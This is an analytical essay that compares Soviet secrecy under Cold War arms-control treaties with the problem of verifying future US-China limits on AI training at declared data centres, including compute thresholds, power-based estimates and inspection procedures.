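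The older, cooler rock at the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries seismic waves better than the rock at the American site in Nevada, so an explosion of the same size produces a higher seismic magnitude. Analysts corrected for the difference, but if the correction was too small, they would overestimate the yield of every Soviet test. If it was too small by 0.2 magnitude units, for example, they would overestimate yields by a factor of 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85, and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of 277.

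Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, recalled how the government handled the question of a Soviet violation in 1987, when he was the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing. The correction in use was much too low, as the geophysicists Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes had argued. The State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not think a violation was probable, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's civilian leadership did. Reagan sided with the agencies that thought a violation was probable. Hafemeister believed politics had affected the process, because the charge helped the administration resist Gorbachev's call to ban all tests.

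In 1988 Americans measured an explosion at the Soviet site directly, with a cable that the shock wave crushed as it spread through the rock. President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Some earlier claims had been extreme. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Alarming Soviet Developments* put a September 1980 test at 320 to 640 kilotons.

Whether the Soviets deployed the SS-16 missile at Plesetsk is less clear. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists called the evidence "shaky at best". Some Russian accounts written since the Soviet collapse describe several dozen SS-16 launchers on duty there from the mid-1970s. If those accounts are right and the launchers stayed in service after 1979, when the Soviets accepted SALT II's ban on deploying the missile, the charge was correct. The SS-25 charge is better supported because of the throw-weights the Soviets later declared.

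### The opening of 1986 to 1991

Gorbachev's policy of openness, or glasnost, gave outsiders a chance to see what the Soviets had been hiding, beginning with the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk. In July 1986 American scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private environmental group, set up seismic monitors near the site. Hoffman reports that the Soviet military strongly opposed this and obtained a promise that the scientists would switch off the monitors if Soviet tests resumed.

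Soviet secrecy sometimes hid weakness. The Pentagon told the public in 1985 that the Soviets had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites, and illustrated the claim with a drawing of a beam firing into the sky from Sary Shagan, a test range in Kazakhstan. In February 1987 Velikhov suggested letting Americans visit the site. The Central Committee refused after its staff warned that visitors would quickly notice how old the equipment was. When the visit went ahead in July 1989, Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist, saw lasers similar to industrial models sold in the West and a computer that seemed to predate the personal computer.

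The Central Committee's reason for refusing is unusually good evidence that the secrecy was military habit, because it comes from secret Soviet advice rather than a later excuse. An American analyst who saw only the refusal in 1987 might well have taken it as a sign of a laser weapon.

Tsypkin warned against inferring too much from such tours. The Soviets chose what visitors saw, so they could be honest about all of it and still hide what mattered. At Sary Shagan they did not show the Americans other installations there or tell them when the laser had been designed. Another group visited a missile command centre that was only 20 feet underground, but it served the ageing SS-11, and the officers would not discuss other missiles. In several cases the visitors mainly confirmed what American intelligence had already published.

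The military disliked even this much openness. A 1989 handbook told officer cadets on leave not to speak with strangers. The defence ministry's newspaper warned that American intelligence was exploiting glasnost and the inspections under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. A navy journal attacked foreign visits to bases and frank reporting about a submarine disaster. Tsypkin concluded that Soviet officers still could not tell treaty verification from espionage. Their resistance continued after their government had decided to comply, which suggests that much of it was habit, or at least did not depend on having violations to hide.

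The INF Treaty provided a better test than the tours, because the Americans had a right to inspect. Hafemeister reports that the Soviets had eliminated 1,846 missiles by the end of May 1991. The United States recorded six violations over that period, which he considered mostly sloppiness and disagreements over procedure. Two missiles turned up at a base from which the Soviets should have removed them. In March 1990 the Soviets refused for ten days to let the Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory at Votkinsk.

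The Soviets objected to the inspection procedures and let the X-rays resume once the Americans changed them, though that refusal had looked suspicious. An American inspector recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the defence ministry was fining the factory for late deliveries, which gave it another reason to be impatient.

A more serious problem emerged in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was destroying SS-23 missiles. The INF Treaty had required the Soviets to eliminate their SS-23s. The Americans discovered that the Soviets had transferred 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The Soviets said they had made the transfers before the treaty took effect, and none of the three countries was a party to it. The Americans still concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and had probably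 violated the rules for destroying the warhead sections.

Hafemeister pointed out that American negotiators had not asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss similar missiles in West Germany. That weakens the legal case. But the Soviets had kept quiet about dozens of missiles during the most cooperative period of the Cold War, while otherwise carrying out the treaty.

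As secrecy eased, a refusal to admit visitors became stronger evidence of something to hide, because a ministry that was complying with its treaties was more likely to let them in by 1990 than in 1980. The biological programme fits this reasoning, since its managers kept it hidden while other officials were showing Americans missile factories. But the inference could still fail. The Soviets turned down a request to visit a suspected laser site near Dushanbe, in Tajikistan, which they said was peaceful, and it turned out to be a station with telescopes for tracking satellites.

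The opening was only a partial test because Soviet leaders chose most of the sites and had begun to want arms reductions at the same time as they relaxed secrecy. Visitors who found no violation in a building in 1989 also could not prove that there had been none in 1981.

### Comparing the cases

The table sorts the main cases by whether the Soviets hid the activity and whether it broke a limit or ban. It does not cover whether the hiding itself broke the SALT rule on concealment.

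| Group | Case | Main later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden and in violation | Biological weapons programme | Defectors, the Sverdlovsk investigation and Yeltsin's admission |
| Hidden and in violation | SS-25 as a second new missile type | Throw-weights declared under START |
| Open and in violation | Krasnoyarsk radar | Katayev's note and Shevardnadze's admission |
| Open and in violation | Late dismantling of submarine-related launchers in 1976 | Soviet admission at the time |
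| Hidden and compliant | Size of nuclear tests | Direct measurement in 1988 |
| Hidden and compliant | Suspected laser site near Dushanbe | Its later use for tracking satellites |
| Unresolved | Yellow rain | Pollen in the samples, but no American withdrawal |
| Unresolved | SS-16 deployment | Conflicting American and Russian accounts |
| Unresolved | SS-23 missiles in Eastern Europe | East German disclosure, but a disputed legal duty |

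The table simplifies some entries. The Soviets hid the SS-25's measurements and the Krasnoyarsk radar's purpose, but they did not hide that either existed. The laser site near Dushanbe is in the compliant group because nobody has shown that it broke a treaty, which is weaker evidence than a full inspection would provide.

Counting the rows would also give a misleading estimate of how often secrecy meant cheating. Most of these cases are on the list because Americans accused the Soviets of a violation. The Soviets also hid thousands of ordinary bases, factories and maps that never led to a charge, so the list includes far too few cases of secrecy without cheating. It also leaves out violations that nobody discovered. The missing cases of innocent secrecy probably far outnumber the undiscovered violations, because the Soviets classified almost everything, but no one can count the undiscovered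 violations.

The table is still evidence that no single pattern explains every case. The biological programme in the first group shows that Soviet secrecy was not mere routine. Secrecy did not reliably signal cheating either, since the Americans found lawful nuclear tests behind the fences at Semipalatinsk.

### Gaps in the Soviet record

Much of the inside evidence comes from the papers of Vitalii Katayev, who worked for the Central Committee. *Register of the Vitalii Leonidovich Kataev papers* (Porfirenko, 2007) lists 20 boxes of manuscripts and one oversize folder at the Hoover Institution. Katayev's job let him see what the party leadership needed in order to negotiate, but he was less likely to have a missile-range commander's orders or the General Staff's plans for deceiving foreigners.

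Uncertain dates can make even good documents hard to use in a dispute about what Soviet officials knew and when. Podvig (2021) translated one document from the collection, an undated note on mobile missiles. He thought it was probably from around 1990 because its missile count matched other records, but some details suggested it might date from as early as 1988.

Historians rely largely on recollections for their accounts of the choice of Krasnoyarsk in 1979. These were published in the 1990s and later, after Ustinov and many of his colleagues had died. The biological programme is better documented, but Russia has kept most of its military files closed. Russia has also kept closed most of the General Staff's files from the 1970s and 1980s, which are the most likely place to find an order to encrypt missile tests and perhaps the reason for it.

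## Reading secrecy around declared AI facilities

As of December 2026, no agreement obliges the United States or China to declare its AI data centres to the other, so no inspector has had to judge why a hall at one of them is locked. The question could still arise soon, because the two governments have begun to talk about AI risks and researchers have worked out in some detail how each could check limits on the other's training of powerful systems. If they agree on such limits, operators will close doors and withhold records for some of the same reasons Soviet officers did, and for some new ones.

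### Diplomacy in December 2026

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, the Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when they began preparing for new talks in 2026.

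Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two sides had held their first round by 24 September. Expectations were modest. Paul Triolo, a consultant, had predicted that the officials would try to agree on basic terms such as the definition of a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

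When Xi visited Washington that week, the two governments formally established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence", its preferred term for AI in general, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) quotes Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, as saying the summit produced "no specific new AI developments".

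The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They did not publicly specify the guardrails. Trump warned there that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

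None of these commitments requires either country to report a data centre, count its chips or admit inspectors. The pledge on military decisions would be hard to verify even with inspections, because it concerns who gives an order. The incident channel can carry an urgent warning, but it is a poor substitute for the Standing Consultative Commission, whose commissioners spent years working through ambiguous evidence about silos and shelters. The two governments have not announced a similar body for AI.

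A declared AI facility would be a site that a state has reported under an agreement and opened to some form of checking. Such facilities are still hypothetical.

### What inspectors could see

Training a powerful AI model usually takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two parts. Inspectors would have to confirm that a state's declarations about how it used large numbers of chips were accurate. They would also have to confirm that nobody was using chips without declaring it, in either a hidden data centre or a known one. If a hall at a declared site were closed to inspectors, they could not complete the second check.

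Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and each country's own intelligence services. The scheme uses satellite images, on which SALT depended, only as a supplement.

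| Feature of the site | How inspectors could check it | What they still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Building layout | Satellite images and visits | What is in the halls |
| Chips | Counting, cameras and supply records | What the chips are computing |
| Power | Meters on the supply | Whether the chips are training a model or serving users |
| Workloads | Activity records, with some jobs run again as a check | Whether the records are complete |

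Some checks on declared data centres would need little new technology. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure the chips stayed there. Checking what the chips do is harder. An operator could keep a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors could rerun part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. The operator would then have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a forbidden training run. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could distinguish between kinds of work if a state were trying to cheat.

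They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. In one version, a group of 128 chips would have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would be enough for answering users' questions but not for taking part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but would not have to read the operator's code.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose banning new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would require approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility, and inspectors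 could demand to visit suspicious sites. The group concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. The ban would be severe, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10²⁴ limit.

### Lawful reasons for secrecy

The strongest innocent reason to keep visitors out of an AI data centre is to prevent theft. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) judged that no company had yet reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Companies therefore could not count on stopping criminal gangs or disloyal insiders, let alone foreign intelligence services, and their security managers would have good reason to worry about inspectors from a rival state.

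Companies also have trade secrets. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave details about computing power and training as examples of information it could not publish because it was commercially sensitive. An inspector would need similar information. A full record of a company's training jobs would show a competitor which methods it had tried and how much it had spent on each.

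Governments may use some halls for military work, or rent space in them. An inspector who measured the activity in such a hall could learn how much an army relied on AI and when it was busiest, even if the agreement did not limit military use.

Fear of attack is the reason for secrecy about AI facilities that most resembles the Soviet one. Coe and Vaynman argued that access which reassures a rival can also make an attack easier. A list of declared data centres would also be a list of targets. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would increase this fear, because it would gather chips into monitored facilities and allow members to go beyond sanctions to disrupt a project they thought dangerous.

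An operator might also be hiding a breach of some other rule. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and in November 2026 it extended the restrictions to overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Belfield suggests inspections could also help show that nobody had smuggled chips. A Chinese operator with smuggled chips would therefore have good reason to keep American inspectors from reading serial numbers, even if every job on those chips complied with the AI agreement.

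Each of these reasons covers only some kinds of secrecy. The risk of theft justifies keeping strangers away from the servers, but it doesn't justify refusing a meter on the power line, which can't copy a model's weights. Trade secrets are a reason to withhold code, and a much weaker reason to withhold the number of chips. Fear of an attack may explain why an operator hides the location of the cooling plant, but not why last month's job records are missing. Inspectors should therefore compare what the operator withholds with what its stated reason would protect.

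### Where the Soviet comparison fails

The Soviet state owned its missiles and the factories that made them. Private companies own many large AI sites, and a company may refuse access that its government would have allowed, or hide things from that government. A refusal at a commercial site is therefore weaker evidence about the state's intentions than a refusal at a Soviet missile range was, although the state would still be responsible for keeping its agreement.

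Outside observers can see less of what an AI facility is doing than they could of Soviet missile forces. Satellites could count Soviet silos, but an AI operator can switch chips from serving users to training a new model by running different software, and the building looks the same afterwards. Missiles also had to be tested in flight, so American radar could follow the SS-25 even when its telemetry was unreadable. No stage of a training run has to happen in the open, so an inspector who loses access to a data centre's records has less other evidence to fall back on.

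Limits on AI would also go out of date faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a hall that needs nine weeks to train a model in 2026 could train an equally capable one in a week in 2028, using the same chips. A covered shipyard that was tolerable in 1972 had no comparable gain in productivity by 1974.

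Belfield notes that only one to three companies can carry out many of the steps in making advanced chips, while sensitive nuclear goods each have between six and 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore estimate how many chips a country should have before visiting any of its data centres, which American analysts could not do for Soviet missiles.

The workforce could also help expose violations. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they would restrict. Whistleblower programmes would give insiders a safer way to report violations than defecting, which is what one Soviet biological weapons scientist did. Baker and colleagues caution that the effectiveness of these programmes is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

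### Two hypothetical sites

Suppose a state has joined an agreement that limits large training runs and has declared two sites. Inspectors may enter every hall at the first site except one, which can draw 20 megawatts (MW) of power, has its own guards, and has never admitted outside visitors. The state disclosed this when it joined.

At the second site, inspectors can enter every hall and have counted 50,000 chips. For half a year, the operator supplied monthly records of what those chips did, as it had agreed to do. Inspectors then asked why the latest records accounted for only 92 percent of the available chip-hours. The operator replied that detailed records were now confidential and sent only a summary.

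The four tests for concealment separate the two sites fairly clearly.

| Test | Hall that was always closed | Records restricted after a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Began before the agreement and has not changed | Began after the agreement, just after a question |
| Focus | Hides everything in the hall | Hides the data that would answer the question |
| Response to complaints | Unknown until inspectors propose another way to check | Less information than before |
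| Innocent reason | Convincing if it names a particular kind of secret | Convincing if something other than the complaint explains the change |

Invented figures can show how differently inspectors might judge a closed hall and restricted records. Suppose they start with a 10 percent chance that each site is being used to cheat. If 95 percent of cheats and 85 percent of those complying would keep such a hall closed, finding it closed raises the chance only to about 11 percent. If 50 percent of cheats but only 10 percent of those complying would restrict their records in this way, the likelihood ratio is 5 and the chance rises to about 36 percent.

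Even at 36 percent, the second site is more likely to be innocent than not. The American shelters over Minuteman silos failed several of the same tests while hiding nothing illegal. The complaint might also have led to the change for an innocent reason. If the inspectors' question revealed how much they could infer from the records, the company might have realised that it was giving away its training methods. The Soviets began encrypting telemetry after a similar discovery.

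### How much the closed hall could hide

The closed hall provides almost no evidence of cheating, but that does not make it safe to ignore. Inspectors still need to know how much damage a cheat could do inside, and the power supply gives them an upper limit:

t = C × p / (P × r)

- t is the shortest time in which the hall could complete a forbidden training run.
- C is the size of that run, in FLOP.
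- p is the power used per chip, including cooling and other equipment.
- P is the most power the hall can draw.
- r is the number of operations each chip performs per second.

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts (kW) in total, a 20 MW hall could run about 14,000 chips, almost 900 times as many as Scher and colleagues would allow outside a monitored facility. If each chip also performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak, the hall would reach the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two days.

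The same hall looks much less alarming under a higher limit. Belfield writes that governments in 2024 were starting to apply extra scrutiny at 10²⁶ FLOP, which the hall would need nearly seven months to reach. He also thought that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, but a run that size would take this hall more than a thousand years.

The result depends on how much power each chip is assumed to use, and newer chips do more work per kilowatt. In Belfield's projection for 2030, a five-gigawatt data centre would run tens of millions of H100-equivalents, or at most half a kilowatt each. At that rate, the closed hall could hold the equivalent of at least 40,000 H100s and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. Inspectors should therefore assume the most efficient chips the state could plausibly have obtained, and revise the estimate as chips improve.

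The limit on power also applies only to a single hall. Scher and Thiergart warn that data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a model jointly. Two or three closed halls that each seem tolerable might therefore be too many together, so an agreement would need to limit the total power of all closed halls in a country.

Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty without entering the hall. They could meter its power supply, and if the reading never rose above 3 MW, the hall could be running at most about 2,100 chips on the original assumption. Limiting the speed of its outside connection would make it harder to use the hall as part of a larger run. If the state accepted both measures, the inspectors could stay outside. If it refused even the meter, protecting weights or code would not explain the refusal. Military secrecy might, since power use can reveal activity, but a monthly maximum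 would reveal much less than a continuous reading.

### How much the missing records could hide

At the second site, the unexplained 8 percent of chip-hours is equivalent to 4,000 chips running all month. At the same speed as before, those chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit in the draft agreement. But chips also break down and sit idle between jobs, and 8 percent is not an absurd amount of time to lose that way. The operator could probably have accounted for the missing hours with a maintenance log, so its decision to withhold the detail is harder to understand.

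Working all month, the 50,000 chips could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. A run at the 10²⁴ limit would use less than 2 percent of that, so the records would have to be accurate to within 2 percent to rule one out. With a limit of 10²⁶, the whole site could not complete a forbidden run in a month, and a rough summary would be enough for inspectors. Because a lower limit requires more intrusive records, it gives complying operators more reason to object, and negotiators who choose one should expect more of those operators to refuse.

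### Redacted access at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access comparable to an employee's. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto the conclusions they publish, though it can remove information that is not public. The arrangement is voluntary, and Anthropic chose the evaluators, so it can't show how rival states would behave. But it is a working example of how to handle secrets that assessors, but not the public, need to see.

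The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

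METR had already seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on them. Without that access and that right, a redaction of that size could look like the Soviet answer to complaints about telemetry. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. They still have to trust METR about what was removed, and METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

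The access was useful for checking the company's public statements. In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty and allowed that the true factor might exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An outsider who had read only the public report could not have made that criticism.

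State inspectors could adopt the same rule about gaps. In a report on the closed hall, they might write that they did not enter, that the hall's power supply limited it to a certain number of chips, and that their finding of compliance covered only the rest of the site. This would be more honest than certifying the whole site, and it would not imply that the hall held a violation.

Trust in the assessor is the harder part to copy. Anthropic could let METR see its secrets because METR doesn't build competing models and has no army. Neither China nor the United States would give the other's officials that kind of access. The two states would need assessors they both trusted, or equipment that let each side check a fact without seeing the evidence behind it.

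### Responses and their costs

When an agreement takes effect, inspectors could record which halls are closed, how much power each can draw, how many chips the open halls hold and which records the operator already keeps. Without this baseline, they could not tell old secrecy from new, which was a weakness of SALT's exemption for current practices. But a baseline also makes existing secrecy legitimate, so states would be tempted to close halls during the negotiations. The baseline might therefore have to describe the sites as they were before the talks began. It would also need regular revision, because a closed hall becomes more capable as training methods improve.

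An agreement should name the data that operators must supply. In the SCC, American officials could not say which telemetry channels they needed without revealing which ones they could read. AI inspectors would have less of this problem, because most of their data would come from the operator under the agreement instead of from secret listening posts. A cheat could learn from the list what inspectors will examine, but intelligence agencies can partly make up for this by watching for things that are not on it. The list may also miss something that later turns out to matter, so the agreement needs a procedure for amending it.

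START's requirement to share nearly all telemetry would be a bad model for AI, because a rule that opened all of a data centre's files would expose the weights and trade secrets that complying operators most need to protect.

Wherever possible, a check should reveal only the agreed fact, as the scanner at the Soviet missile factory did. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared job may fail to answer in time, and the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. Other checks could test a model inside a protected part of a chip, where neither side could copy it.

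Many of these tools do not yet exist in a form that rival states could trust. Baker and colleagues expect determined states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they discuss need years of development. Until then, inspectors would need more physical access, which exposes more secrets. A refusal would therefore be more ambiguous now than after narrow checks became available. Funding the development of these checks would help inspectors recognise honest states as well as catch cheats.

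Inspectors should first raise a problem in private. A company can admit to a security breach or a careless clerk more easily if the admission won't be in the newspapers, and a government can change course without appearing to give in. But the public may suspect a cover-up, and a cheat can use private talks to gain time. The two governments could reduce both risks by keeping an agreed record of each question and answer, which they would publish if they failed to settle the matter.

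Deadlines for answering questions are the usual remedy for delay, but they would have to leave time to act before a site could exceed the limit. The SALT partners spent about four years on the suspicious Soviet silos. The 50,000 chips at the second site could reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours, so no realistic deadline would prevent a violation. The same chips would need about two months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, so a deadline of two or three weeks would leave time to act.

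Where the limit is low, inspectors need a temporary safeguard while the two sides talk, like the Soviet pause in some submarine sea trials in 1976. An operator that has stopped supplying records could agree to install no new chips and to run only jobs that inspectors have already approved. These restrictions would be expensive for a business whose customers expect service, so inspectors should lift them as soon as they receive an adequate answer.

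If the operator still withheld the records, inspectors would have to decide how to classify the refusal. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural breach, or could presume, as in nuclear non-proliferation, that a state which refuses is breaking the underlying rule. The presumption puts strong pressure on cheats, but it would have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq in 2003. A finding of procedural breach is safer as a first step because it is true whatever the operator's motive and still justifies a penalty.

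For the second site, a reasonable sequence of responses would be:

1. Ask privately for the specific records, and offer to have an assessor trusted by both sides read them on the premises.
2. Set a deadline and apply the temporary safeguard.
3. If the deadline passes, record a breach of procedure and inspect the site more often.
4. If the operator also rejects every narrower check, suspend deliveries of new chips and publish the record of the dispute.
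5. Accuse the state of a forbidden training run only with evidence of one, such as a witness, an unexplained model or chip-hours that cannot be accounted for in any lawful way.

The closed hall should start lower on this scale because its owner has broken no promise. Inspectors would first ask for the meter and the limit on outside connections. They would treat the hall as a breach only if the agreement required those measures and the state refused them.

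Moderate penalties matter most, because states will hesitate to use extreme ones. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and allow countries to escalate to disrupting a dangerous project. A threat to disrupt a data centre gives complying states another reason to hide its layout, so it could produce some of the secrecy it is meant to punish. Belfield's preferred incentive is access to advanced chips for as long as a state complies. That works only if the state can buy the chips. Washington already restricts China's access to the best ones, and Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of those it could still buy. The United States would therefore have to offer China more chips under an agreement before it could threaten to withhold them.
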